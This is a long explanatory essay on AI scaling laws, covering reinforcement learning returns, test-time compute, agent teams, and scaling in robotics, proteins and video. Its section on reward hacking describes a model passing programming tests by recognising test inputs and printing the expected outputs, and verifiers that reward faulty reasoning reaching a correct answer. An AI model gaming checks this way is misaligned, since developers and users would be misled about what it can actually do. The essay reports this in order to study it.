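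Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods could also make the curve steeper, as they did in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues. In their longest run, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain took only about five times the compute. That result isn't directly comparable with Ord's figure, because the model was small and the ceiling was 64.5%. It does show how much the returns depend on what a developer holds fixed. For one model and one set of problems, gains can come quickly and then stop. Further progress then depends on raising the ceiling, and the curve doesn't show what that would take.

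Ord's essay *How well does RL scale?* linked the poor returns to how little information each attempt provides. In the online discussion, one commenter pointed out that a constant disadvantage would delay progress but not flatten the curve on a logarithmic scale, whereas attempts that get longer during training could flatten it. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows as the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Ord agreed that this might explain part of the pattern. The commenter still expected the returns to be poor, but not as poor as Ord had estimated.

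Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning lets models do things that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of extra thinking time. Ord agreed that it lets models make good use of longer reasoning, but noted that users then have to pay for that reasoning every time they use the model. Epoch AI accepts this but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year.

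### Beyond the training problems

For many uses, such as giving advice or writing a report, no program can reliably check the answer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics would be far more valuable if the improvement carried over to such work. Cheng and colleagues tested their models on benchmarks of programming, knowledge, planning and general abilities. Training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but its effects on other tasks varied. When Qwen and Google's Gemma were trained on the same problems, one improved and the other got worse on many of the other tasks. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but didn't help on every benchmark.

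According to the researchers, training favours whatever strategies earned rewards, so performance on another task improves if it needs the same strategies and falls if it needs ones that training has made rare. For example, a model that earned its rewards through algebra might try algebra on a puzzle it could solve only by checking every case. The researchers fitted this explanation to results they already had, and they don't offer a way to predict the effect on a new task. Benchmarks also need some way of marking answers, so even good results wouldn't establish how well a model gives advice.

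### When the score rises without the ability

Reinforcement learning improves whatever the verifier rewards, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 programming problems. During training, it learns to pass the tests on another 30 by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Its score rises from 40% to 70%, but its programming hasn't improved.

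Testing on problems held back from training doesn't solve this if the same kind of verifier marks them, because the trick may work there too. The score could even follow a smooth curve that a developer forecasts accurately while being wrong about what the model can do.

Mathematics has a milder version of the problem, because most verifiers check only the final answer and so reward faulty reasoning that reaches it. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Of the six problems the trained model answered correctly, only four had valid reasoning. The original model had valid reasoning for five of six, excluding one unclear case. This sample is too small to show whether training made faulty reasoning more common. To find out, researchers would need to check the reasoning repeatedly during training and plot the share of valid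 solutions alongside the score.

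## Does more computation at answer time reliably give better answers?

A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it use more compute on each question. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call this test-time scaling and distinguish it from methods that change the model itself during use. The extra compute can go into longer reasoning, repeated attempts, or a search in which a verifier scores partial solutions and drops the weak ones. It can also go into several copies of the model that work as a team of agents, using tools, dividing up the task and sending each other messages.

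### From board games to reasoning models

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained networks of many sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with less training could play equally well if it searched through more continuations before each move. With ten times the training compute, a program needed only about one-fifteenth of the search compute to play at the same level. Hex is a favourable case because its rules determine who has won and a search can check where a line of play leads, whereas most questions people ask a language model have no such rules.

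OpenAI reported a similar pattern for language in September 2024, in two charts for its reasoning model o1. Accuracy on AIME, the American school mathematics competition, rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute in one chart and of inference compute in the other. Ord's reading of the second chart works out to about 9 percentage points per doubling of inference compute. OpenAI also combined long reasoning with repeated attempts, and reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model chose from 1,000.

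The best way to use extra compute depends on how hard the question is. Charlie Snell and colleagues studied this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), using competition mathematics and a version of Google's PaLM 2. On easy problems, the model did best by revising one answer repeatedly. Harder problems needed separate attempts or a search guided by a verifier. Choosing the method by difficulty could match the accuracy of picking the best of many attempts while using about a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty. With extra inference compute, the model could also beat one 14 times its size, except on the hardest problems, where a larger model helped more.

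### Why repeated attempts give slow gains

The chance that a model fails every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of independent attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so at least one succeeds 63% of the time. Every further 100 attempts multiplies the chance of failure by 0.37 again, and after 1,000 attempts it is about 1 in 23,000.

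Scores on whole benchmarks improve much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising, often along a curve close to a power law. One open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with a single attempt at each and 56% with 250.

Rylan Schaeffer, who also led the work on emergent abilities as a mirage, explained the discrepancy with another group of colleagues in 2025. A benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty. The model soon solves the easy ones, and progress then depends on problems with tiny success rates. Take an invented benchmark on which the share of problems with a success rate below p is √p. That puts 10% of the problems below a success rate of 1%, and 1% of them below 0.01%. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are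 mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k, and these make up roughly 1/√k of the benchmark. The average success rate works out at one in three, so it is instructive to compare this benchmark with one on which every problem has that success rate:

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if every problem has a success rate of 1/3 | Unsolved on the mixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
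| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | Practically none | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 2.8% |

On the mixed benchmark, cutting the unsolved share by a factor of 10 takes about 100 times as many attempts. In general, if the share of problems with a success rate below p shrinks as p^a for small p, the unsolved share after k attempts falls as k^(−a). The exponent therefore depends on both how good the model is and how many nearly impossible problems the benchmark contains.

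Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, build this spread into a forecast. They describe the success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1 that has two constants, a and b. The expected share of problems solved in k attempts is then

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. (The mixed benchmark above is the case a = 0.5, b = 1.) They also show that a forecaster who uses only the average success rate will always predict too much from repetition, unless all the problems are equally hard. The table shows how large that mistake can be. With 100 attempts, the average alone would lead a developer to expect a perfect score, and about one problem in eleven would still be unsolved.

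### Finding the right answer among many

Generating more answers is of little use without a way to identify the correct ones. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B competition mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% at 10,000. But when they had to choose one answer per problem, by a vote or with a trained scoring model, the share answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over that range, even with the method that improved most.

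Voting can fail because all the attempts come from one model with the same misconceptions. The attempts are statistically independent, since each uses fresh random numbers, but voting tends to select the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered. A vote among 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right. If the common wrong answer came up only 20% of the time, voting would push accuracy towards 100%.

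A verifier can rescue a rare correct answer, but it needs to be very accurate. Suppose that it accepts every correct answer and also accepts 1% of wrong ones, and that the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that the accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 30% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change these figures. The same verifier that is excellent on easy problems is worthless on the hardest ones, where a developer most wants thousands of attempts. The most impressive gains from repeated attempts come from mathematics and programming, in large part because those fields have exact checkers, or at least good tests.

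### When longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. This differs from the inverse scaling in McKenzie's contest, where performance fell as models got larger. Some of the tasks surround a very simple counting question, such as how many fruits someone has, with irrelevant probabilities or code. With more reasoning, Claude models increasingly tried to use the irrelevant material. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted it better, but tended to mistake questions for famous puzzles they resembled. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As they reasoned for longer, some models relied less on hours of study, the sensible predictor, and more on weaker predictors such as sleep. Solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

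Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the tasks can't show how common such failures are. Evidence from ordinary benchmarks comes from Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. They generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on four datasets, three of them from AIME. The fourth was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They split each model's attempts into short and long, and compared accuracy on problems for which they had both:

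| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

For every model, short attempts at easy problems were right more often than long ones. The models differed on hard problems, where Qwen3-32B did twice as well when it wrote more. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning methods that the models' developers used, some of which are known to favour certain lengths.

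Researchers call it "overthinking" when a model loses accuracy by reasoning too long. A model might reach the right answer, then keep reasoning and replace it with a wrong one. But comparing short and long attempts can't prove that the extra reasoning caused the error, because a model that makes a mistake early may write more while trying to correct it. In that case, stopping it sooner would not have helped. The experiments by Gema and colleagues give stronger evidence about the cause because they varied how much reasoning the models were told to do.

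Either way, the pattern can be used to save compute. Michael Hassid and colleagues (2025) ran many attempts in parallel, stopped the rest once the first few had finished, and took a vote among those few. For some models, this also improved accuracy.

### No strategy wins everywhere

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four ways of using the extra compute. Three of them started from eight attempts and took a vote among them, kept the shortest, or kept the longest. The fourth was beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability. The table leaves out the longest attempts, which never beat an ordinary vote at the same cost once the researchers compared the best settings of each. It shows scores on AIME 2024:

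| Model | Beam search | Vote | Shortest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 26.7% | 43.3% | 26.7% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 83.3% and 86.7% is a single problem, too small to be meaningful. Qwen3-32B's drop from 90% to 40% is too large to dismiss as noise. A developer who tested the shortest-attempt method only on DeepSeek-R1, where it matched voting with a fraction of the tokens, would have made a serious mistake by using it on Qwen3-32B.

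Voting was the most consistent method, though it often used the most computation. Beam search benefited least from added computation. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply when the search kept more than two partial answers, and no model clearly gained from a wider search. Beam search relies on the model's own probabilities, so it favours text to which the model assigns high probability, which may not be correct. These results therefore aren't evidence against search with a verifier.

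Agarwal and colleagues do report that, for each type of model, the best result at a given budget kept improving as the budget grew, as long as they could choose the method. But they chose the best method after seeing the scores, while a developer has to choose beforehand, so this is a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

### Smaller models with more attempts

Inference compute also affects how developers should train a model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one. If the larger model solves a problem 30% of the time, the smaller model needs a 3.5% success rate per attempt to have the same chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. With a 5% success rate, that chance rises to 40%.

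Roberts and colleagues turned this trade into a scaling law. They added a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

Here L is the negative logarithm of the chance of success within k attempts, averaged over a task's problems, and G and γ are two more fitted constants. Training still takes 6ND operations. Inference takes 2Nk operations per token, so a budget of C_inf allows k = C_inf / (2N) attempts. A larger N therefore leaves room for fewer attempts, a drawback the original law didn't include. With an inference budget of 140 billion operations per token, Chinchilla could make one attempt, a model with 7 billion parameters could make ten, and one with 700 million could make a hundred.

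The best choice under this law is a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. A second approach, which predicted accuracy through the beta distribution, favoured even smaller models. The researchers then trained new models in the recommended range, and these consistently beat models that followed the Chinchilla ratio at the same inference budget. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, though models trained on so much text were harder to fine-tune.

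Developers already had a reason to train small models for longer, since these cost less to run. Repeated attempts strengthen that reason, but the result has limits. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes that someone can pick out the right one. The calculation also assumes that every model writes attempts of the same length. The tasks, such as elementary science questions and short arithmetic problems, were simple enough for models with under a billion parameters, and the forecasts for large budgets are long extrapolations. Repeated attempts also don't help with problems that the small model can never solve.

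### What larger budgets bought on open problems

Research mathematics is a demanding test because nobody knows the answers, but a computer can still check a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

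Of the five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved anything. It solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, many of them with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
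| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The five solutions took over $220,000 of compute in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, so the average cost of a solved problem rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. One would expect this when problems vary in difficulty. Astra solved two of the problems every time, three some of the time, and the other 63 never.

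All four successes on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped them before they finished. Repeating the $300 attempts might therefore have achieved much less than allowing longer ones. The experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of more attempts from that of longer ones, because Epoch AI also varied the agents' set-up and gave some problems more attempts than others. Epoch AI describes the additional attempts as unsystematic and doesn't count them in Astra's score.

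The failures also don't show that the remaining problems were beyond the model. Astra made between two and five attempts at most of them. If it had a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about half the time. Epoch AI (2026) later listed 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Requiring a formal proof also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone. One earlier AI disproof of an Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean version had to prove a deep result that mathematicians usually cite.

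The benchmark is useful because it reports failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that the solutions AI companies announce are "a numerator without a denominator", since nobody outside the companies knows how many problems they tried. Reported costs can also be incomplete. When OpenAI's model solved ten open problems, the reported price was $2,000, but Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, pointed out that a fair price would include failed attempts and part of the model's development cost.

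### Teams of agents

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) observed that many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that this wouldn't last. OpenAI has since trained models alongside other agents and given them tools for sending messages. In September 2026, it announced that around 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours (about a century of work for a single agent), had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

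The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that such numbers are misleading. In an essay on the blog Noahpinion, he accepts that more agents get work done faster, but holds that they do little to help a system solve harder problems. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents (an exponent of 0.5), doubling the output takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. If output grows logarithmically, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount. Naam reads the best experiments on larger teams as showing gains that are logarithmic or worse. Forecasts of an explosive acceleration in AI research assume much larger gains. In one model he cites, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers.

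Evidence from the developers mostly supports him. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Anthropic found performance rose most between one agent and ten, and much less after that. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the Navier–Stokes proof needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but testing this would have been very expensive. He attributed less than 10% of the success to teamwork and most of the rest to the strength of the underlying model.

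Large teams of agents can even do worse than small ones. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard showed each agent part of a national flag and had the group agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the study, says that the best team size was 16. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. Conversation thus made the problem of correlated errors worse. Mixing different models helped, according to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, presumably because different models make different mistakes. The best size of 16 is probably specific to the flag task.

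The type of task matters at least as much as the number of agents. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared five ways of organising agents and found large gains on work that splits into parallel parts, but little benefit, or even lower scores, on work where each step depends on the one before. For example, ten agents can read ten financial reports at once, but they can't do much to speed up a calculation where each line depends on the previous result.

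The best evidence against Naam is a September 2026 study by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, which Understanding AI also describes. On some benchmarks, teams of agents scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only the team ever finished. The teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. If these results hold more widely, teams can do things that a lone agent can't do at any speed, but the evidence so far is a few examples.

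Ord's estimate is also less pessimistic than Naam's. He uses a measure from economics in which N workers get as much done as N^λ workers who don't get in each other's way. For teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, he estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to human teams. A hundred agents would then do the work of 10 to 25, and 10,000 would do the work of 100 to about 630. Those returns diminish, but far more slowly than logarithmic returns would.

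The two estimates concern different things, so they conflict much less than they appear to. Ord's λ describes how quickly a team gets through work, while Naam asks how hard a problem it can solve. But speed can lead to greater ability when the work is research that goes into the next model. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that technology can also improve the capacity to use many researchers at once. Developers have only recently begun training agents to cooperate, so the returns measured in 2026 may reflect current training more than any permanent limit. On the evidence so far, Naam is right about current large teams, but his extrapolation to a billion agents is much less secure.

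### When extra compute is dependable

The most dependable gains come from repeated attempts at problems that a model can sometimes solve and a program can check exactly. Later attempts can't undo a valid proof, so the share of solved problems never falls. A developer can also use a modest number of attempts to estimate how success rates vary across problems, and forecast the gain from that. The forecast is least reliable for the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, as they would on a problem it could never solve. The developer then can't tell whether further attempts would raise the share of solved problems or leave it level.

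When no exact checker exists, a developer can test the chosen method on similar questions with known answers, using several amounts of computation, before paying for it at scale. Voting should help if the most common answer is usually right. The developer has to test the same model they plan to use, since two models of similar strength can respond in opposite ways to longer reasoning. They should also report results for easy and hard questions separately, because a gain on one group can hide a loss on the other.

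Comparisons between a team of agents and a single agent often unfairly favor the team by giving it more compute. Ten agents working for an hour use about ten times as much compute as one agent working for an hour, so a higher score may come from the extra compute alone. A fairer test compares the team with a single agent that has the same total compute budget and as much time as it needs, and also with independent attempts that together use that same budget.

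## Do the same gains appear outside text?

Early scaling laws also covered data other than text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained very similar networks on images, video, mathematics problems and captioned pictures. Loss fell smoothly with scale on all of them. Whether the lower loss produced anything useful varies by field.

### One formula, many exponents

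Henighan and colleagues turned every kind of data into a sequence of tokens. An image became a list of colour values, three for each pixel, and the model predicted each value from the ones before it. For video, a separate network first compressed each frame into 256 tokens. In every field, the loss fitted the same formula:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is either model size or training compute, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and x₀ and α are fitted constants. The exponents for model size differed widely:

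| Data | Exponent α | Cut in reducible loss from doubling the model |
|---|---|---|
| Video, in 16-frame clips | 0.24 | 15% |
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 15% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 10% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 9% |

The exponent of only 0.070 for text isn't comparable with these exponents because the researchers couldn't estimate a floor for text. The Chinchilla law, which includes a floor, has an exponent of 0.34.

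The compute needed for a near-perfect image model can rise steeply with resolution. According to the fitted curves, lowering the reducible loss to 1 for a whole 8 × 8 image would take about half of GPT-3's training compute, and doing so for a 32 × 32 image would take about 10²³ times as much. Henighan and colleagues point out that practical tasks don't need such a model.

They also found that the best model size grew as compute to the power of about 0.7 in every field. Hoffmann and colleagues later revised the figure for text to about 0.5, so the agreement between fields, which had suggested a universal rule, may have come partly from shared methods.

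Two of their experiments tested whether lower loss made the models more capable. When they fine-tuned the image models to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even after the loss on generating images had nearly reached its floor. The last small reductions in loss evidently reflected information useful for classification. In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than any in training, but a small model with the same loss on familiar problems would have done about as well.

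### Robots need variety more than repetition

A robot's policy, the model that controls it, turns camera images into movements. In imitation learning, the policy learns from recordings of people doing a task. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments on pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers recorded demonstrations with hand-held grippers in up to 32 places, then tested the robot in new places with new objects and scored each trial from 0 to 1.

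The gap between the robot's score and a perfect one shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and 64 objects, 800 demonstrations worked about as well as 6,400. Four people then spent an afternoon recording two new tasks, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. In eight new places, the robot folded towels successfully in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged a charger in 90%.

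But each power law rests on only six data points. The researchers extrapolated one of them and calculated that a score of 0.99 at placing the mouse would take 1,191 places, 37 times as many as they had tried. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), a similar study with up to 16 objects, found that exponential and saturating curves fitted best. More variety helped in both studies, but the shape of the curve differed, so extrapolating far beyond the data is risky.

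*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three training sets of equal size. Training on a sample from every task and setting led to an average score of 0.46 on four test tasks, compared with 0.36 for a sample restricted to the most relevant tasks and 0.33 for one restricted to a few settings. With varied data, the score rose from 0.47 at 100,000 demonstrations to 0.58 at a million. If the fitted curve held indefinitely, reaching 0.9 would take tens of millions of times that many demonstrations.

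Some variety in the data was harmful. People perform the same movement at different speeds, which gives the policy conflicting examples. Correcting for this improved the score as much as training on 2.5 times as much data would have.

Developers have since collected much larger datasets. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers in over 1,700 settings. In the company's own tests, success in unfamiliar environments rose from about 25% to 75% as the training data grew, and extra data helped much more than a larger model, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*. On RoboDojo, a difficult simulated benchmark, the model succeeded only 13.9% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the next best model.

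More training data can improve a robot's performance in new settings even when tests in familiar ones show little change. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports on robot policies that first learned from video filmed from a person's viewpoint. Increasing the video from 100 to 50,000 hours raised success in new scenes from 49.1% to 73.2%, while success in familiar conditions stayed between 87% and 89%.

Model size seems to matter more once data are plentiful. In the 2024 experiments, enlarging the part of the policy that generates movements didn't help, but enlarging the part that processes images did. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes training on 270,000 hours of recordings. The company found that models with a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

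### The cost of a millimetre

A robot that works in any kitchen may still be too clumsy for a factory. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, used a simulated robot arm to measure how much data precision requires. One task was to push a square peg into a hole. They varied the clearance, P, and fitted the number of demonstrations, N, needed for a given success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

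The constant c is a limit that more data can't overcome, and for this task it was 2.35 mm. Their published constants, which fit the data if the logarithms are to base 2, give:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

Most of the 90% column is extrapolated, since typical training sets had 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. The pattern is still clear enough to affect what a developer should buy. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist lowered c, which extra data could not have done.

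High reliability is also difficult on real robots. The Robot Report relays Generalist's claim that its next model, GEN-1, succeeds 99% of the time on tasks where earlier models succeeded 64% of the time. The company acknowledges that some jobs need more than 99%. With a 99% success rate, a robot that packs 1,000 boxes a day would fail on about ten of them.

Many of the smoothest robot scaling curves measure the error in predicting a demonstrator's next movement, rather than task success. Generalist found that this error falls as a power law in the amount of data, and *HumanScale* (2026) reports a steady fall in a similar measure between 100 and 5,000 hours of human video. But Xu and colleagues and the 2024 researchers both found that this kind of error doesn't reliably predict whether the robot completes the task. Generalist and Xiaomi also report higher success on physical robots, which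 is much better evidence.

### Proteins and a loss that barely moves

A protein is a chain built mainly from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a model can learn to predict the next amino acid the way a language model predicts the next word. *RITA* (2022) describes four such models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. Their loss followed a power law with an exponent about 1.5 times the one the paper gives for text.

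*Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) gives a much less encouraging comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own model | 35 million | 11.43 |
| ESM2 | 15 billion | 10.98 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | 10.81 |

The largest model has nearly 2,900 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its loss is only about 2% lower. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law for text, it would be about 45% lower. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two large models come from earlier reports and the training methods differ. Still, such a small improvement is hard to reconcile with a steep power law that continues to large sizes. This may be because evolution leaves many positions in a protein free to vary, which would make much of the loss irreducible.

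A small fall in loss could still matter to biologists. *Modeling Protein Using Large-scale Pretrain Language Model* (2021) reports a loss of 1.335 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 1.318 for one with 3 billion. The larger model scored nearly twice as high as a baseline at predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size.

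Biologists also want to know which mutations damage a protein. A model can estimate this by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the original and mutated sequences, on the theory that evolution tends to remove harmful changes. But those probabilities also reflect which organisms scientists have sequenced most often. A model of proteins or genomes could therefore get better at predicting sequences without getting better at predicting harm, and only laboratory measurements can show whether its predictions of harm have improved.

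### Videos that look right and move wrongly

Video generators show a similar gap between looking realistic and obeying physics. *Principia* (2026) tests whether generated motion respects physical relationships, such as a longer pendulum swinging more slowly. Six generators all scored about 0.8 on VBench, a test of visual quality, but between 0.14 and 0.42 on the physics test. The better-looking models were no more likely to get the physics right.

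Larger versions of two models gave mixed results:

| Physics test | Cosmos-2.5, 2 to 14 billion parameters | Wan2.2, 5 to 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | +0.24 | +0.40 |
| Pendulum | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Inertia | +0.13 | +0.26 |
| Gravity | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| Bouncing | −0.09 | +0.35 |
| Momentum | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The larger Wan model improved a great deal on most tests, so scale can help with physics. But the Cosmos model grew by a larger factor and gained much less, and neither improved on momentum. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

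*CRONOS* (2026) found that openly available models struggled to generate even short clips of basic events, such as a falling object. Human raters scored event quality below 2 out of 5 on average for every model they rated except Wan2.2, which averaged 2.68. Some models kept the background and objects stable but did not show the event in the prompt.

### Why some fields gain more

The results are easier to compare side by side:

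| Field | What grew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in new scenes | Human video, from 100 to 50,000 hours | Success rose from 49% to 73% |
| Robots in familiar conditions | Human video, from 100 to 50,000 hours | Success stayed at 87% to 89% |
| Protein sequences | Parameters, from 35 million to 100 billion | Perplexity fell from 11.4 to 10.8 |
| Physics in video | Parameters, by a factor of 3 to 7 | Large gains on some tests, losses on others |

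Among these cases, scaling most clearly helped robots in new settings, and protein prediction gained the least for the resources added. This is partly because the added human video covered situations missing from the robot models' earlier training, whereas the larger protein models mostly had more parameters.

The supply of data also differs. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) attributes much of AI's recent progress to the huge amounts of training data available. People had already written most of the text that language models needed, but they hadn't recorded how they grip and move things, so robotics companies have to pay for those recordings. Robots may be improving quickly partly because their data started out so narrow, in which case the gains will slow as useful variety becomes harder to add.

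Another difference is how closely the training objective matches the task. The answer to a question is text, so a model that predicts text well is close to answering questions. In a video, a ball that bounces too high changes only a few pixels, so the mistake barely raises the loss. Training that targets such mistakes can then help more than making the model larger. *PhysVid* (2026) shows examples in which a model with physics-aware training produced more plausible motion than one over eight times larger, though a few chosen examples are weak evidence.

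Fields also differ in how easy their results are to check. It's easy to see whether a robot has folded a towel, but each check takes a physical trial, and the 2024 experiments took more than 15,000 of them. Physical realism in video is harder to score. Published results for the generator OpenSora on one physics benchmark, collected in *PhysVid*, range from 0.17 to 0.43. Some other tests compare a generated video with real footage, so the score depends on how well the two line up. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) instead measures the motion directly, using 1,280 videos from eight models. Researchers can't fit a reliable scaling law to physical realism until they agree on how to score it.

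Results from text therefore support the modest general claim that larger models, given enough varied data, usually predict that data better, and that the improvement often follows a power law with a floor. Developers can't use them to determine the exponent or the floor in another field, and for proteins the remaining improvement may be tiny. The results also can't show whether better prediction will help with the task a model is meant for. A developer moving into a new field has to measure that separately, by testing models on the task itself at several scales and in unfamiliar conditions.

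## Have the leading models since GPT-3 improved as the curves implied?

The commercial models released since GPT-3 test the scaling laws far outside the range of compute that researchers used to fit them. The test is messy because scale is rarely the only thing that changes from one model to the next. The leading developers also rarely published their models' losses, so until November 2026 outsiders had to judge mostly from product releases and leaks.

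### The slowdown reports of 2024

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarises the evidence. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google hadn't released a new large model for a year. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year", then removed those words from its website.

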